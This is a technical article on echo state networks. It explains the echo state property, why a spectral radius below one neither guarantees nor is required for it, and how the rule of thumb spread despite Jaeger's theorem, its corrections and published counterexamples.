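# The echo state property and the spectral-radius condition in echo state networks

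## Echo state networks and the property they need

An echo state network is a recurrent neural network, meaning that its units feed their outputs back to one another. Its internal connections are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that lead from the network to its output. The fixed recurrent part is called the reservoir, and the trained output layer is called the readout. Engineers use these networks on time series, for example to forecast a chaotic system from past measurements or to recognise spoken digits.

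Herbert Jaeger, then at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, proposed echo state networks in 2001. Wolfgang Maass independently developed a similar design, the liquid state machine, and people now group both under "reservoir computing". The approach was appealing partly because older methods of training recurrent networks were difficult to use. Lukoševičius and Jaeger explain in *Reservoir Computing Approaches to Recurrent Neural Network Training* that these methods adjusted every weight in small steps to reduce the error. A small step could push the network into a different kind of behaviour, where the error gradient was no longer informative. The methods also required so much computation that they could only train networks of some tens of units.

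Leaving the interior alone removes that difficulty, but it also means that training can't correct the interior. The reservoir has to work well from the start, and above all, the effect of its initial state has to fade over time. This requirement is the echo state property. The usual way to get it is to scale the internal weight matrix until its spectral radius, a number explained below, is less than one. This usually works, but the condition does not guarantee the property in general, and a network can have the property without meeting the condition, as Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel explained in *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property* (2012). As recently as October 2026, *CGDT-CESN* (2026), a paper on forecasting several series at once, said that the condition "ensures the echo state property".

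### The network and its readout

At each time step the reservoir computes a new state from its old state and the latest input:

x(n+1) = tanh(W x(n) + W_in u(n+1))

Here x(n) is the state at step n, a list of N numbers, one for each unit. The input u(n+1) may be a single measurement or several. The N × N matrix W holds the internal weights, and W_in holds the weights from the input to the units. Tanh acts on each unit separately and maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Many versions add a constant bias or let each unit keep a fraction of its old value (a "leaky" unit), but this equation is the standard case.

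The readout is usually a weighted sum, y(n) = W_out x(n), and training sets only W_out. Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, demonstrated this on a toy problem in which the input was a sine wave, sin(n/5), and the desired output was half its seventh power. The reservoir had 100 units and about 5% of the possible connections, each with a weight of +0.4 or −0.4, which gave W a spectral radius of about 0.88. Jaeger started the reservoir in the all-zero state, drove it with the sine for 300 steps, and discarded the first 100 states. He then used linear regression to find the 100 output weights that brought the weighted sums closest to the desired outputs over the remaining 200 steps. His readout also applied a tanh to the sum, which he inverted before the regression. On new data the mean squared error was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

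Current practice differs mainly in adding a penalty on large output weights, because such weights would make the prediction very sensitive to small differences in the reservoir state. In the tutorial *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026) minimise the squared error plus γ times the squared size of W_out. For any positive γ, this problem has exactly one solution, which a computer finds by solving one system of linear equations.

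The discarded first stretch is called the washout. In *Adaptive Nonlinear System Identification with Echo State Networks*, Jaeger dropped the first 200 of 1,200 steps in a harder task, learning to imitate a system whose output depends on its last ten inputs and outputs. The all-zero starting state is arbitrary, so the early states partly reflect that choice rather than the data. Magri and colleagues write that after the washout, the state should be up to date with the observed system and independent of the starting state. Whether the washout achieves this depends on the reservoir.

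During training, the network is in driven operation, receiving measured data at every step. To forecast further ahead, users often switch to closed-loop operation, in which the network receives its last prediction as its next input. In *Error Bounds and Periodic-Point Approximation in Autonomous Echo State Networks*, Abbajee, Anderson and colleagues (2026) write the closed-loop update with the extra term W_in W_out x(n) inside the tanh. Stability therefore depends partly on the trained weights, and the echo state property of the driven reservoir is not enough to determine it.

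### One history, one state

Jaeger's definition looks backwards in time. Fix a range U of permitted inputs and a bounded range A of permitted states (strictly, both must be compact, which for sets of numbers means closed and bounded). Now imagine an input that has been arriving for ever: …, u(−2), u(−1), u(0). A sequence of states is compatible with this history if each state follows from the one before it by the update equation. The network has the echo state property if, for every input history from U, any two compatible state sequences agree in the present. The present state is then a function of the input history alone,

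x(0) = E(u(0), u(−1), u(−2), …),

and this is the "echo" in the name.

Without the bound on the states, even a unit that plainly forgets its past would fail the definition. For example, a single linear unit that receives no input and halves its state at every step could have been at 0 throughout its history, but it could also have followed the sequence …, 8, 4, 2, 1, which puts it at 1 today instead of 0. The bound rules out the second sequence because its states grow without limit the further back one goes. Tanh units satisfy the bound automatically, since their states cannot leave the range from −1 to 1.

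An equivalent definition runs forward in time, so it doesn't require running the network from the infinite past. If two copies of the reservoir start in different states and receive the same input, the distance between them must go to zero. The exact condition is slightly stronger. A single sequence of numbers δ₀, δ₁, δ₂, …, tending to zero, must exist such that after h steps the two copies are at most δ_h apart, whatever their starting states and whatever the input from U. In his original report, Jaeger allowed a different sequence for each input. Tobias Strauss pointed out that this was too weak to match the backward definition, and Jaeger published a correction in 2010. Yildiz and colleagues also use the corrected version.

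The correction also matters in practice. With one sequence δ_h for all inputs, for any chosen tolerance, a single washout length brings the copies that close together on every input in the range. If the sequence could vary from input to input, a washout long enough for the training data might be too short for the next data set. Jaeger also proved that a sufficiently long stretch of recent inputs, known to a suitable precision, determines the present state to a given precision, whatever values in the range the older inputs took.

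Both forms of the definition include U, so the property depends on both the weights and the range of inputs. The same reservoir can have the property for one range and lack it for another.

Without the property, training only the output can fail. Suppose that under the same input the reservoir can settle into either of two patterns of activity, depending on where it started. The regression fits W_out only to the pattern that occurred in the training run. If the network later starts somewhere else and settles into the other pattern, the readout applies its weights to states they were not fitted to. The training error may still be tiny, so it does not reveal the problem. A longer washout does not help, since the two patterns never merge. A method that trains all the weights could try to change W to remove the second pattern, but here W is fixed. Finding output weights that give the right answer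 on both patterns would require training data from both, and knowledge that there were two.

### Two ways to measure a matrix

Whether two copies converge depends on how W changes the difference between them, and there are two common ways to measure this change.

An eigenvector of W is a nonzero vector v that W only rescales, so that W v = λ v, where the factor λ is the eigenvalue. (Eigenvalues can be complex, in which case W rotates as well as rescales.) The spectral radius, ρ(W), is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. The largest singular value, σ_max(W), is the greatest factor by which W can lengthen any vector in a single step. It can be much larger than the spectral radius but never smaller, because W scales the length of each eigenvector by |λ|.

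Take the matrix

W = [[0.5, 4], [0, 0.5]]

with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the spectral radius is 0.5, and one might expect this matrix to halve things. Yet it sends the vector (0, 1), of length 1, to (4, 0.5), of length 4.03. The largest singular value is about 4.06. If W acts on the result again and again, the lengths run 4.03, 4.01, 3.00, 2.00, 1.25, 0.75, and only at the sixth step is the vector shorter than it was at the beginning. From there it shrinks quickly, to about 0.08 after ten steps and 0.00015 after twenty. The spectral radius correctly foretells the end of this story and misses the beginning. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) treats such temporary growth as a useful resource, since it enriches the reservoir's response to its input.

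Random reservoirs show the same gap between spectral radius and largest singular value in a milder form. Jaeger reused the 100-unit network from the sine example in another task, after scaling its weights down to a spectral radius of about 0.44, and reported a largest singular value of about 0.89. Multiplying a matrix by a constant multiplies both numbers by that constant, so at the original spectral radius of 0.88, this network's W could stretch some differences by a factor of nearly 1.8 in one step. This proportionality also makes the spectral radius easy to set. In *A Practical Guide to Applying Echo State Networks*, Lukoševičius (2012) describes generating a random W, dividing it by its spectral radius, and multiplying by the desired value. For symmetric matrices, the two numbers are equal. Abbajee and colleagues build their reservoirs from symmetric matrices, so for them a spectral radius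 below one does guarantee the property, but a typical random reservoir is not symmetric.

If σ_max(W) is below one, W is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor at every step. A spectral radius below one guarantees only that the distance tends to zero over time, and only if the same matrix acts at every step.

### Why the rule looks natural

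Remove the tanh for a moment, so that the update is x(n+1) = W x(n) + W_in u(n+1). Run two copies on the same input and subtract one equation from the other. The input term is the same in both and cancels. If d(n) is the difference between the two states, what remains is

d(n+1) = W d(n), and therefore d(n) = Wⁿ d(0).

A linear reservoir forgets its initial state, whatever the input, if and only if Wⁿ tends to zero, which happens exactly when the spectral radius ρ(W) is below one. Every difference between states then eventually dies out, though it may grow for a while first, as in the example above. If some eigenvalue has absolute value one or more, a difference along its eigenvector never dies out.

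In the long run, each step multiplies the difference between two states by roughly the spectral radius, ρ(W). The difference therefore halves in one step when ρ(W) is 0.5, in about seven steps at 0.9 and in about 69 steps at 0.99. The effect of a past input fades at the same rate as that of a past state, so the spectral radius is a natural parameter for adjusting the network's memory.

A real reservoir is close to linear when its activity is small, because tanh(z) is almost equal to z near zero. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* derives the rule by replacing the update with its linear approximation around zero, and concludes that the property holds if ρ(W) is below one. This conclusion is correct for the approximation, but the network's activity need not stay near zero, where the approximation is accurate.

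### What tanh changes

The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and falls towards 0 on either side. It is 0.42 at an argument of 1, 0.07 at 2, and about 0.01 at 3. A unit with a large total input therefore has an output near 1 or −1 that hardly moves when the input changes a little.

For two copies of a tanh reservoir, the difference now obeys

d(n+1) = S(n) W d(n),

where S(n) is a diagonal matrix with one damping factor for each unit. Each factor is an average slope of tanh between the arguments that the unit receives in the two copies, so it lies between 0 and 1. The input has not cancelled this time. It helps to decide where on the curve each unit sits, and so how strongly that unit damps the difference. A strong input can push many units into the flat parts of the curve, and in that way a reservoir may forget its start even though its spectral radius is above one.

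Tanh never amplifies anything, but it can raise the spectral radius of the matrix that acts on small differences between the copies. A network of two units shows how. Let both rows of W be (1.2, −1.2), so that each unit receives 1.2 times the difference between the two units' states. In the linear case, both units hold the same value after one step, and both are at zero after two. The spectral radius is 0, and the network forgets its initial state completely. Now suppose that the second unit is far out on the tanh curve, where the slope is 0.1, while the first stays near zero. The matrix that acts on small differences now has rows (1.2, −1.2) and (0.12, −0.12), which give it an eigenvalue of 1.08. Small differences between the copies grow by 8% a step for as long as the units stay there. The linear network forgot so quickly because its two units cancelled each other, and damping one of them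 makes that cancellation incomplete.

The largest singular value does not have this problem. Damping factors of at most 1 cannot lengthen a vector, so if W shortens every difference between states by at least a fixed factor, S(n)W does too, whatever the units' states and the input. Jaeger's 2001 theorem rests on this short argument.

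## 2001 to 2009: the theorem, the observation and the rule of thumb

In Jaeger's theorem, Proposition 3 of the 2001 report, part (a) gives a condition on W that guarantees the echo state property, and part (b) gives one that rules it out. Some matrices meet neither condition, and the usual recipe for building a reservoir produces such matrices. Jaeger acknowledged that he could not offer conditions "both easy to check and equivalent to echo states".

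### What the theorem proves

Suppose that the largest singular value of W is some number Λ below one. Part (a) then guarantees that a tanh reservoir with these weights has the echo state property for every input. The proof completes the argument at the end of the previous section. If two copies in states x and x′ receive the same input, tanh cannot lengthen the difference W (x − x′), so after one step

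new distance ≤ ‖W (x − x′)‖ ≤ Λ ‖x − x′‖.

Each further step multiplies the bound by Λ. Two states of a reservoir with N tanh units are at most 2√N apart, the distance between opposite corners of the cube [−1, 1]^N, so after h steps the copies are at most 2√N Λ^h apart. This bound does not depend on the input or the input weights, so a user who meets the condition can choose W_in freely.

The bound also gives a washout length. For Jaeger's scaled-down 100-unit network, with a largest singular value of 0.89, the bound starts at 20 and drops below 0.001 after 85 steps. In an actual run, the effect of the starting state should fade much faster, since the spectral radius was only about 0.44, but 85 steps are enough for any starting state and any input.

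Under part (b), a tanh reservoir whose weight matrix W has a spectral radius above one lacks the echo state property for any input range that contains zero, provided that all states in [−1, 1]^N are admissible. The proof compares two histories under zero input. In the first, the reservoir has always been in the all-zero state, which persists because tanh(0) = 0. In the second, the reservoir was extremely close to zero in the distant past, but not at zero. A spectral radius above one makes the zero state unstable, so this small deviation grows. Both histories satisfy the update equation under the same input, yet they end in different states.

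Jaeger's smallest example is a single unit with a weight of 2. If its input weight is 1, the update is x(n+1) = tanh(2x(n) + u(n+1)). Under zero input, a state s does not change if tanh(2s) = s, which holds at zero, about +0.96 and about −0.96. Near zero, each step roughly doubles a deviation. Near ±0.96, tanh is so flat that each step cuts a deviation to about a sixth. Two copies that start at 0.01 and −0.01 are at about 0.96 and −0.96 after ten steps, and they remain there.

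The same unit also shows how the backward definition fails. If its present state is 0.5, solving the update equation backwards gives earlier states of 0.27, 0.14, 0.07, 0.04 and so on, approaching zero. These states all lie between −1 and 1, so the bound that ruled out the linear unit's second history in the previous section does not rule out this one. After an endless run of zero inputs, the unit could be anywhere between −0.96 and 0.96.

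Both provisos in part (b) matter. If the admissible states are limited to those between 0.5 and 1, the unit with weight 2 stays in that range under zero input, because its next state always lies between tanh(1) = 0.76 and tanh(2) = 0.96. The argument of tanh is always at least 1, where the slope is at most 0.42, so each step multiplies the difference between two states by at most 2 × 0.42 = 0.84. The unit therefore has the echo state property on this range at zero input, despite a spectral radius of 2.

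Jaeger used the example to show what happens when the input range does not include zero. If every input lies between 3 and 4 and all states are admitted again, the argument 2x + u is at least −2 + 3 = 1, and the same factor of 0.84 makes the update a contraction. Jaeger left this as an exercise, with a hint that tanh is below 1/2 from 1 onwards, which is true only of its slope. He concluded that a steady background component in the input can sometimes turn a network without echo states into one that has them, and thought that this might interest people who study biological neural networks. A constant bias inside the tanh has the same effect.

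The echo state property is necessary for a usable reservoir, but this example shows that it is not sufficient. After one step with inputs in [3, 4], the unit's state is at least 0.76, so its next argument is at least 4.5, and every later state lies between 0.9997 and 1. The influence of the starting state disappears almost at once, but the state also contains almost no information about the input, and a readout would have to work with differences in the fourth decimal place.

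Under its two provisos, part (b) rules out the echo state property when the spectral radius is above one, so a radius of at most one is necessary. People easily misread it as showing that a radius below one is sufficient, but it doesn't cover that case.

For leaky units, the spectral radius of W is not even the right number for part (b). Take the update

x(n+1) = (1 − c) x(n) + c tanh(W x(n) + W_in u(n+1)),

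in which each unit keeps a share 1 − c of its old value. Jaeger proved a parallel proposition for such networks. In this form of the update, a largest singular value below one still guarantees the property, but the matrix whose spectral radius must not exceed one is now c W + (1 − c) I, where I is the identity matrix. A single unit with weight −1.5 and c = 0.5 shows the difference. Depending on the slope of tanh, one step multiplies a small difference by something between −0.25 and 0.5. The distance between two copies therefore at least halves at every step, whatever the input, although the spectral radius of W is 1.5.

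### The gap between the bounds

Jaeger turned the two parts into a range of scalings. Generate any matrix W̃ and multiply it by a positive number α. Both the largest singular value and the spectral radius grow in proportion to α, so part (a) applies for all α below

α_min = 1 / σ_max(W̃),

and part (b) applies for all α above

α_max = 1 / ρ(W̃).

The theorem guarantees that the network has echo states below α_min and, if zero is a permitted input, that it has none above α_max. It does not cover the values in between.

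The 100-unit network from the sine-wave demonstration, which was used to introduce the method, shows roughly how wide this range is. With weights of ±0.4, it had a spectral radius of about 0.88 and a largest singular value of about 1.78. By calculation, part (a) applies to this network for weights up to about ±0.22, and part (b) applies from about ±0.45. The original weights were therefore in the gap, fairly close to the upper end.

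One can check this without the reported singular value. The largest singular value of W is at least the length of any column, because each column is the result of applying W to a state of length 1, with one unit at 1 and all others at 0. A column with seven nonzero weights of ±0.4 has length 0.4 × √7 = 1.06, which already breaks the condition in part (a). With 100 possible connections and a 5% chance for each, a column has five nonzero weights on average, and about 23% of columns have seven or more. The chance that none of 100 columns does is about three in a trillion. Jaeger did not report this calculation either, but it shows that almost certainly no theorem of the time guaranteed the echo state property for his demonstration network.

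He trusted it instead because, in his "by now extensive" experience with scaling matrices, networks had echo states even when α was only marginally smaller than α_max. In his instructions for training, he recommended obtaining a suitable reservoir "by way of Proposition 3(b)", because every standard network with a spectral radius below one had had echo states "in all experiments carried out so far". The input weights had made no difference, nor had the weights of connections from the output back into the reservoir. He labelled these claims as observations.

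Scaling the matrix below α_min is safe, but it usually makes the network forget too fast. Jaeger trained a 400-unit network to play "The House of the Rising Sun" in an endless 48-step loop, with its own output as its only input. The melody, coded as numbers, contains eight zeros in a row, so the network had to remember at least nine steps to know when the next note was due. Training produced a stable melody at spectral radii of 0.79, 0.91 and 0.99, but not at 0.69, where the largest singular value was still about 1.49. To satisfy part (a), Jaeger would have had to reduce the spectral radius to about 0.46, well below the value at which training had already failed.

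The scaled-down 100-unit network did satisfy part (a). Brief pulses arrived at random on its twenty input channels, and it had to indicate which channel had pulsed last. The trained feedback from the outputs held the memory, and fast forgetting inside the reservoir was an advantage. The condition in part (a) can therefore be useful in practice, but it restricts the user to reservoirs with a short memory of their own.

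Jaeger (2004) described how he tuned his reservoirs by trial in *Method for supervised teaching of a recurrent artificial neural network*, a US patent application that goes back to a European filing of October 2000. According to the application, a reservoir with zero input should settle into the same stable state from every starting state. If the task needs a long memory, the reservoir should be stable only by a small margin. One network with 20 units and connection weights of ±0.5 kept oscillating faintly without input. Jaeger multiplied the weights by 0.98, and the oscillation died away.

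He built another network with 100 units and 5% of the possible connections, like the one in the sine-wave demonstration. It was stable with weights of ±0.45 and would have become unstable at ±0.475. This agrees well with the limit of about ±0.45 that part (b) gives for the demonstration network, given that random matrices vary. Tuned this way, the network learned to repeat its input after delays of 10, 20 and 40 steps, with mean squared errors of 0.0012, 0.0013 and 0.0027.

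This way of working explains why the spectral radius looked decisive. As the weights of a random reservoir are scaled up, it stops coming to rest under zero input when the spectral radius is close to one. But no finite number of runs can cover every starting state and every input, and the weights in these networks were independent random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative. The observation is therefore good evidence about matrices of that kind, but not about any particular matrix that someone has designed or modified.

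In the 2001 report, Jaeger listed wave generators, word recognisers, controllers and several chaotic systems among his successes, but almost all of them ran on the same two reservoirs, of 100 and 400 units, so the range of tasks adds limited evidence. Among the open questions at the end of the report, he asked how to relax the condition in part (a), which he called too restrictive, into a more useful one. Later authors found less strict conditions that still guarantee the echo state property.

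### Two corrections

Wolfgang Maass found an error in part (a) as first printed. Jaeger thanked him in the acknowledgements of the revised report but did not describe the error. The statement and proof above come from the corrected version.

The other error was in the definitions and stayed in the report for eight years. Tobias Strauss found it in 2009 while writing a diploma thesis at the University of Rostock. It concerned the forward-running condition, which Jaeger called "state contracting" and which, as the previous section explained, needs a single sequence δ_h for all inputs. Deriving the backward condition from the forward one requires this single sequence.

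The echo state property is about the present state after an infinitely long history. To derive it from a condition that runs forwards, one starts two copies of the network h steps ago, runs them up to the present, and then lets h grow. Each value of h gives a different starting point, and so a different input sequence. The original wording required the distance between the copies to go to zero along each sequence, but allowed the speed to differ from one sequence to the next. Copies that started 100 steps ago might converge for good only after 1,000 steps, and copies that started 1,000 steps ago only after 10,000. Each pair would converge eventually, but not by the present, so the present state could still depend on the starting state, however long ago the copies started.

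Jaeger missed this in his first proof because he replaced the ever longer input sequences with a single limiting sequence. Such a limit resembles the original sequences over any fixed stretch at the beginning, but the proof needed a resemblance at the end of each run, which comes later and later as the sequences get longer.

Jaeger (2020), in *Erratum note for the techreport, The “echo state” approach*, credited Strauss with finding the error, correcting it and supplying the new proof. In that proof, μ_h is the largest distance that can remain between two copies after h steps, over all starting states and all inputs in the range. Suppose that μ_h does not tend to zero. Then there are arbitrarily long runs that end with the two copies at least some fixed distance ε apart. The final states all lie in a closed and bounded range, so the pairs of final states accumulate around some limiting pair,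 whose members are also at least ε apart. Since the runs are arbitrarily long, both members are compatible with the same infinite input history. That history then permits two present states, so the network does not have the echo state property. Therefore, if the network does have the property, μ_h tends to zero and is the single sequence that works for all inputs.

The correction leaves part (a) of the theorem unchanged. Its bound, 2√N Λ^h, does not depend on the input, so it was already uniform. A spectral radius below one does not give such a bound for a tanh reservoir.

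The property also matters for noisy or incomplete data, because it implies that recent inputs, known precisely enough, determine the present state to within any tolerance ε. Jaeger proves this result, Proposition 2, by dividing the tolerance in two. He first chooses a number of steps h large enough that anything before the last h inputs can change the present state by less than ε/2. The present state depends continuously on those h inputs, so he can then choose a precision δ fine enough that errors in them contribute less than another ε/2. Maass and colleagues called this behaviour "fading memory".

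Without it, a readout would be unreliable even if the starting state were known exactly, because a rounding error in an old measurement could still affect today's prediction. Proposition 2 shows that suitable values of h and δ exist, but not how large h must be. Under part (a), one can calculate h from Λ. In the gap between the two bounds, the user has to find a washout length by experiment.

### How the observation became a rule

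Jaeger's own publications show the change in wording, sometimes within a few pages. In the system identification paper he presented at NIPS in 2002, he first described contraction as a sufficient condition and then added that "in practice it was found that a weaker condition suffices", namely a spectral radius below one. The verb "suffices" fits both conditions, although only the first had been proved sufficient and the second rested on experience. For the experiment, he reported scaling a random matrix with 100 units to a spectral radius of 0.8, "thus ensuring the echo state property". In the two networks of the 2001 report, the largest singular value was slightly more than twice the spectral radius. If the ratio was similar here, the largest singular value was about 1.6, so part (a) did not guarantee the property.

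*A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks* (Jaeger, 2002) was more careful, but it probably did more to spread the rule because it offered a recipe. Its section on the mathematics of echo states quotes part (b) but omits part (a), so a reader who learned the method there learned about the spectral radius but not the largest singular value. Jaeger conceded that part (b), at face value, doesn't help in finding a network that works. He then reported that networks with a spectral radius below one had consistently turned out to have echo states, and recommended the scaling procedure from the previous section, with a target below one. The input weights and any feedback weights could be of any size. He wrote that the result is an echo state network, "or more honestly, has always been found to be" one, but this caveat is easily lost when the procedure is copied into a program.

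The recipe was also attractive because users had to choose a spectral radius anyway, since it governs how slowly the reservoir responds. Jaeger recommended values between 0.7 and 0.98, smaller for fast signals and larger for slow ones. He also plotted the training error of a sine-wave generator against the spectral radius and called a proper setting crucial. Choosing the spectral radius thus seemed both to adjust the memory and to guarantee that the memory fades.

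In the same tutorial, Jaeger stated his belief as a conjecture "for the mathematically adventurous". It concerns an N × N matrix whose entries are drawn independently and uniformly from the range −1 to 1, and which is then rescaled to a spectral radius of 1 − δ. The conjecture is that for any small positive δ and ε, there is a network size N for which the result is an echo state network with probability 1 − ε. This claim is much weaker than the rule people took from the tutorial, because it covers only large random matrices of one kind and allows exceptions even among those. If true, it would explain Jaeger's experience, but it would not guarantee that a given matrix has the echo state property.

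The tutorial contains the old state-contracting condition, with a remark that there is "some subtlety" in letting the sequence depend on the input. Strauss found that this dependence was wrong. Jaeger revised the tutorial several times after 2009, mostly to correct typing errors, but did not change the definition.

By 2009 the rule was so common that Lukoševičius and Jaeger objected to it in their survey. They wrote that many publications in the field expressed the "unfortunate misconception" that a spectral radius below one is necessary and sufficient for the echo state property. They explained that a tanh reservoir with zero input loses the property if its spectral radius exceeds one. With nonzero input, including a bias, it can have the property even when the spectral radius is above one. A spectral radius below one does not guarantee the property either.

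Yet the passage as a whole still supports using the rule in practice. Just before these sentences, the two authors wrote that scaling the spectral radius below one assures the property "for most practical purposes", and cited the 2001 report, which had offered this as an observation. They considered failures with a spectral radius below one hard to construct with ordinary tanh units and stated that "in practice this does not happen". They also noted that users rarely bother with conditions that guarantee the property, except perhaps in critical control tasks where stability has to be provable. A practitioner could reasonably conclude that the rule is wrong in theory and safe to use. For random reservoirs, which nearly everyone used, that was a fair reading of the evidence in 2009. Three years later, Jaeger and his co-authors published counterexamples.

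Lukoševičius and Jaeger also confused the terms in the survey when they wrote that a matrix with a spectral radius below one is, "using another term", contractive. The 2002 conference paper had treated contractivity as the stronger condition and a spectral radius below one as the weaker condition that seemed to suffice. The matrix in the previous section with both eigenvalues at 0.5 is contractive in the survey's sense but not in the usual one, because it can stretch a vector to four times its length in one step. Jaeger made a similar slip in the 2001 report, where his proof for leaky units describes σ_max, the largest singular value, as "the largest eigenvalue of W". Readers of either text could understandably have thought that the spectral radius and the largest singular value were interchangeable.

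Jaeger's (2007) article *Echo state network*, in the online encyclopedia Scholarpedia, distinguished more clearly between what had been proved and what had been observed. A later revision, which cites work from 2012, states that conditions on singular values guarantee the echo state property. It describes the success of spectral radii below one as an empirical observation, and refers to a "far-spread but erroneous identification" of the property with such a radius. Jaeger also noted, as the tutorial had not, that with larger input the spectral radius can be further above one before the network loses the property.

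Correct accounts are easy to find today. The IEEE topic page *Echo state networks* calls the rule a working heuristic "rather than a guarantee" and says Jaeger's original sufficient condition was based on the largest singular value. But the stronger version still appears in new work, including texts for students.

One example is *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, from September 2025, in which Francesco Caravelli calls a spectral radius below one "sufficient (but not necessary)" and later writes that the echo state property holds under this condition. Before making the linear approximation discussed in the previous section, he reduces the property to the requirement that the reservoir's activity die out without input. This step already leaves out the inputs that could move the units to a different part of the tanh curve.

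Magri and colleagues come closer to the original theorem in their April 2026 introduction to chaotic prediction. They write that for reservoirs with tanh units and zero input, a spectral radius below one is sufficient but not necessary for the echo state property. The 2009 survey, which they cite in the same passage, makes the opposite statement about the same conditions, that a radius above one destroys the property.

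The claim is false even when restricted to zero input. If the spectral radius is below one and there is no input, the zero state is stable against small disturbances, so a reservoir that starts close enough to zero returns there. The echo state property requires the reservoir to return to zero from every admissible starting state, but one that starts far away may never get close. A largest singular value below one rules this out, because every step then brings the reservoir nearer to zero from any state. With only the spectral radius below one, a second pattern of activity can exist away from zero and sustain itself indefinitely. Yildiz and colleagues used analytical examples in 2012 to show that the criterion fails.

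## 2006 to 2012: networks that forget nothing despite a spectral radius below one

Linsker and Grinstein (2006) published a counterexample, including all four of its weights, more than five years before Yildiz and his co-authors published theirs. It appears in *Learning and Representation Capabilities of Echo State Networks*, an IBM research report dated 27 November 2006. Most of the report is about how well echo state networks learn sine waves, but the last part tests Jaeger's observation that a spectral radius below one had always been enough for the echo state property.

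The two authors drew between 2,000 and 10,000 random matrices for each network size, with every weight uniform between −1 and 1, and scaled each matrix to a spectral radius of 0.99. They discarded the matrices that were safe or nearly safe according to a refined version of the largest singular value, which the next section explains. They ran each remaining network with zero input from a random starting state with entries between −0.5 and 0.5. The echo state property requires every such run to approach zero. Because a network with a spectral radius of 0.99 can settle very slowly, some runs lasted a million steps.

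Some runs never approached zero. The published example is

W = [[3.6136, −1.9339], [4.3328, −2.0476]].

The weight matrix has a trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of 1.566 and a determinant of 0.980, so its two eigenvalues are complex, with absolute value 0.99. A state close enough to zero therefore spirals to zero. But the network also has a resting state at about (0.841, 0.938). There, unit 1 receives 3.6136 × 0.841 − 1.9339 × 0.938 = 1.225, and tanh(1.225) is 0.841. Unit 2 receives 1.723, and tanh(1.723) is 0.938. This resting state attracts nearby states, and a run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) ends there.

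Failures became rarer as the networks grew. The last column of the table, the product of the two before it, shows failures as a share of all matrices drawn.

| Units | Matrices kept after screening | Failures among those kept | Failures among all drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 30% | about 1.5% | about 0.45% |
| 4 | about 60% | about 0.5% | about 0.3% |
| 8 | about 90% | about 0.2% | about 0.18% |

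Linsker and Grinstein concluded that the trend was consistent with Jaeger's conjecture that almost all sufficiently large random matrices of this kind have the echo state property. The trend is real but less steep than their percentages suggest, because screening removed most of the small matrices and few of the larger ones. Among all matrices drawn, the failure rate fell by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 7.5. At eight units, 0.2% of the matrices kept is between 4 and 18 networks, a small basis for extrapolating to a reservoir of several hundred units.

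The rates are also likely to be too low, because a single run can miss a second pattern of activity. In networks of two units, widening the range of starting values from ±0.01 to ±0.1 and then to ±1 raised the failure rate from 0.05% to 0.7% and then to 1.7%. A user who always starts the reservoir at or near zero, as Jaeger did in his sine-wave demonstration, would rarely notice the problem.

The report seems to have had little influence. In their 2009 survey, Lukoševičius and Jaeger still described failures with a spectral radius below one as hard to construct, although a few in every thousand very small networks drawn at random had failed this way. The 2012 paper doesn't cite the IBM report either, but it explains why such networks exist, which the IBM report did not try to do.

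### Two units with three possible fates

The main example of Yildiz and colleagues has two tanh units, zero input and the matrix

W = [[0, 10], [−0.012, 1.1]].

Written out, the update is

x₁(n+1) = tanh(10 x₂(n))
x₂(n+1) = tanh(−0.012 x₁(n) + 1.1 x₂(n)).

The eigenvalues are the roots of λ² − 1.1λ + 0.12 = 0, which are 0.977 and 0.123. The spectral radius is therefore 0.977, so by the popular rule this network should forget its starting state.

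If the network starts at (0, 0.05), its state after one step is (0.46, 0.055), so unit 2 has moved slightly further from zero. Unit 2 then falls to 0.050 after ten steps, about 0.025 after fifty, and below 0.001 after two hundred. We would expect this slow fading from a spectral radius just below one.

When the network starts at (0, 0.5), its state is (1.00, 0.501) after one step and (1.00, 0.457) after ten. By a hundred steps it has settled at (0.9997, 0.438). Putting these values back into the update confirms that this is a resting state. Unit 1 receives 4.38, and tanh(4.38) is 0.9997. Unit 2 receives −0.012 + 0.482 = 0.470, and tanh(0.470) is 0.438. Near this state, each step reduces a small deviation by about 11%, so the network returns to this state after a slight disturbance. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a start at (0, −0.5) leads to the mirror image, (−0.9997, −0.438).

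Without any input, the network's state therefore depends indefinitely on which of three regions it started in, and a longer washout does not change this. By calculation, the region that leads to zero is a narrow band that covers about 8% of the square of possible states. The other 92% leads to one of the two outer resting states. If unit 1 starts at 0, for example, the state decays to zero only if unit 2 starts between about −0.077 and 0.077.

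The example refutes the statement by Magri and colleagues about tanh reservoirs with zero input. Abbajee and colleagues, who cite the 2012 paper, call the spectral-radius condition a "heuristic proxy" for the echo state property.

### Why stability at zero is not enough

The two units have opposite effects on unit 2. Unit 2 excites itself with a weight of 1.1, and on its own this would make any small activity grow by 10% a step. Unit 1 restrains it. Near zero, unit 1 copies the previous value of unit 2, magnified ten times, and sends it back with a weight of −0.012, which subtracts 0.12 times that previous value. What remains is a gain of about 1.1 − 0.12 = 0.98. (The exact figure is 0.977, because the restraint arrives one step late and is based on a slightly larger value.)

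The restraint on unit 2 grows only while unit 1 rises with it, and unit 1 soon saturates. When unit 2 is at 0.3, unit 1 receives an input of 3 and is already at 0.995. It can never subtract more than 0.012 from unit 2's input, while unit 2's self-excitation keeps growing in proportion to unit 2. At 0.3, the self-excitation adds 0.33 and the restraint subtracts 0.012. Since tanh(0.318) is 0.308, unit 2 rises. It stops at 0.438, where its own tanh curve has flattened enough to offset the excess.

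The eigenvalues of W describe the balance between the units only near zero, where both respond fully. They don't indicate which unit will saturate first. The cancellation is incomplete, as in the opening section, but here the network's own activity keeps unit 1 saturated, so the imbalance can last forever.

The IBM matrix works in the same way without weights as far apart in size as 10 and −0.012. It came from an ordinary random draw, and its weights all lie between 1.9 and 4.4 in size. Unit 1 excites itself with a weight of 3.6, and unit 2 inhibits it with a weight of −1.9. Since unit 2's output cannot exceed 1, the inhibition cannot exceed 1.9 in size, but the self-excitation can.

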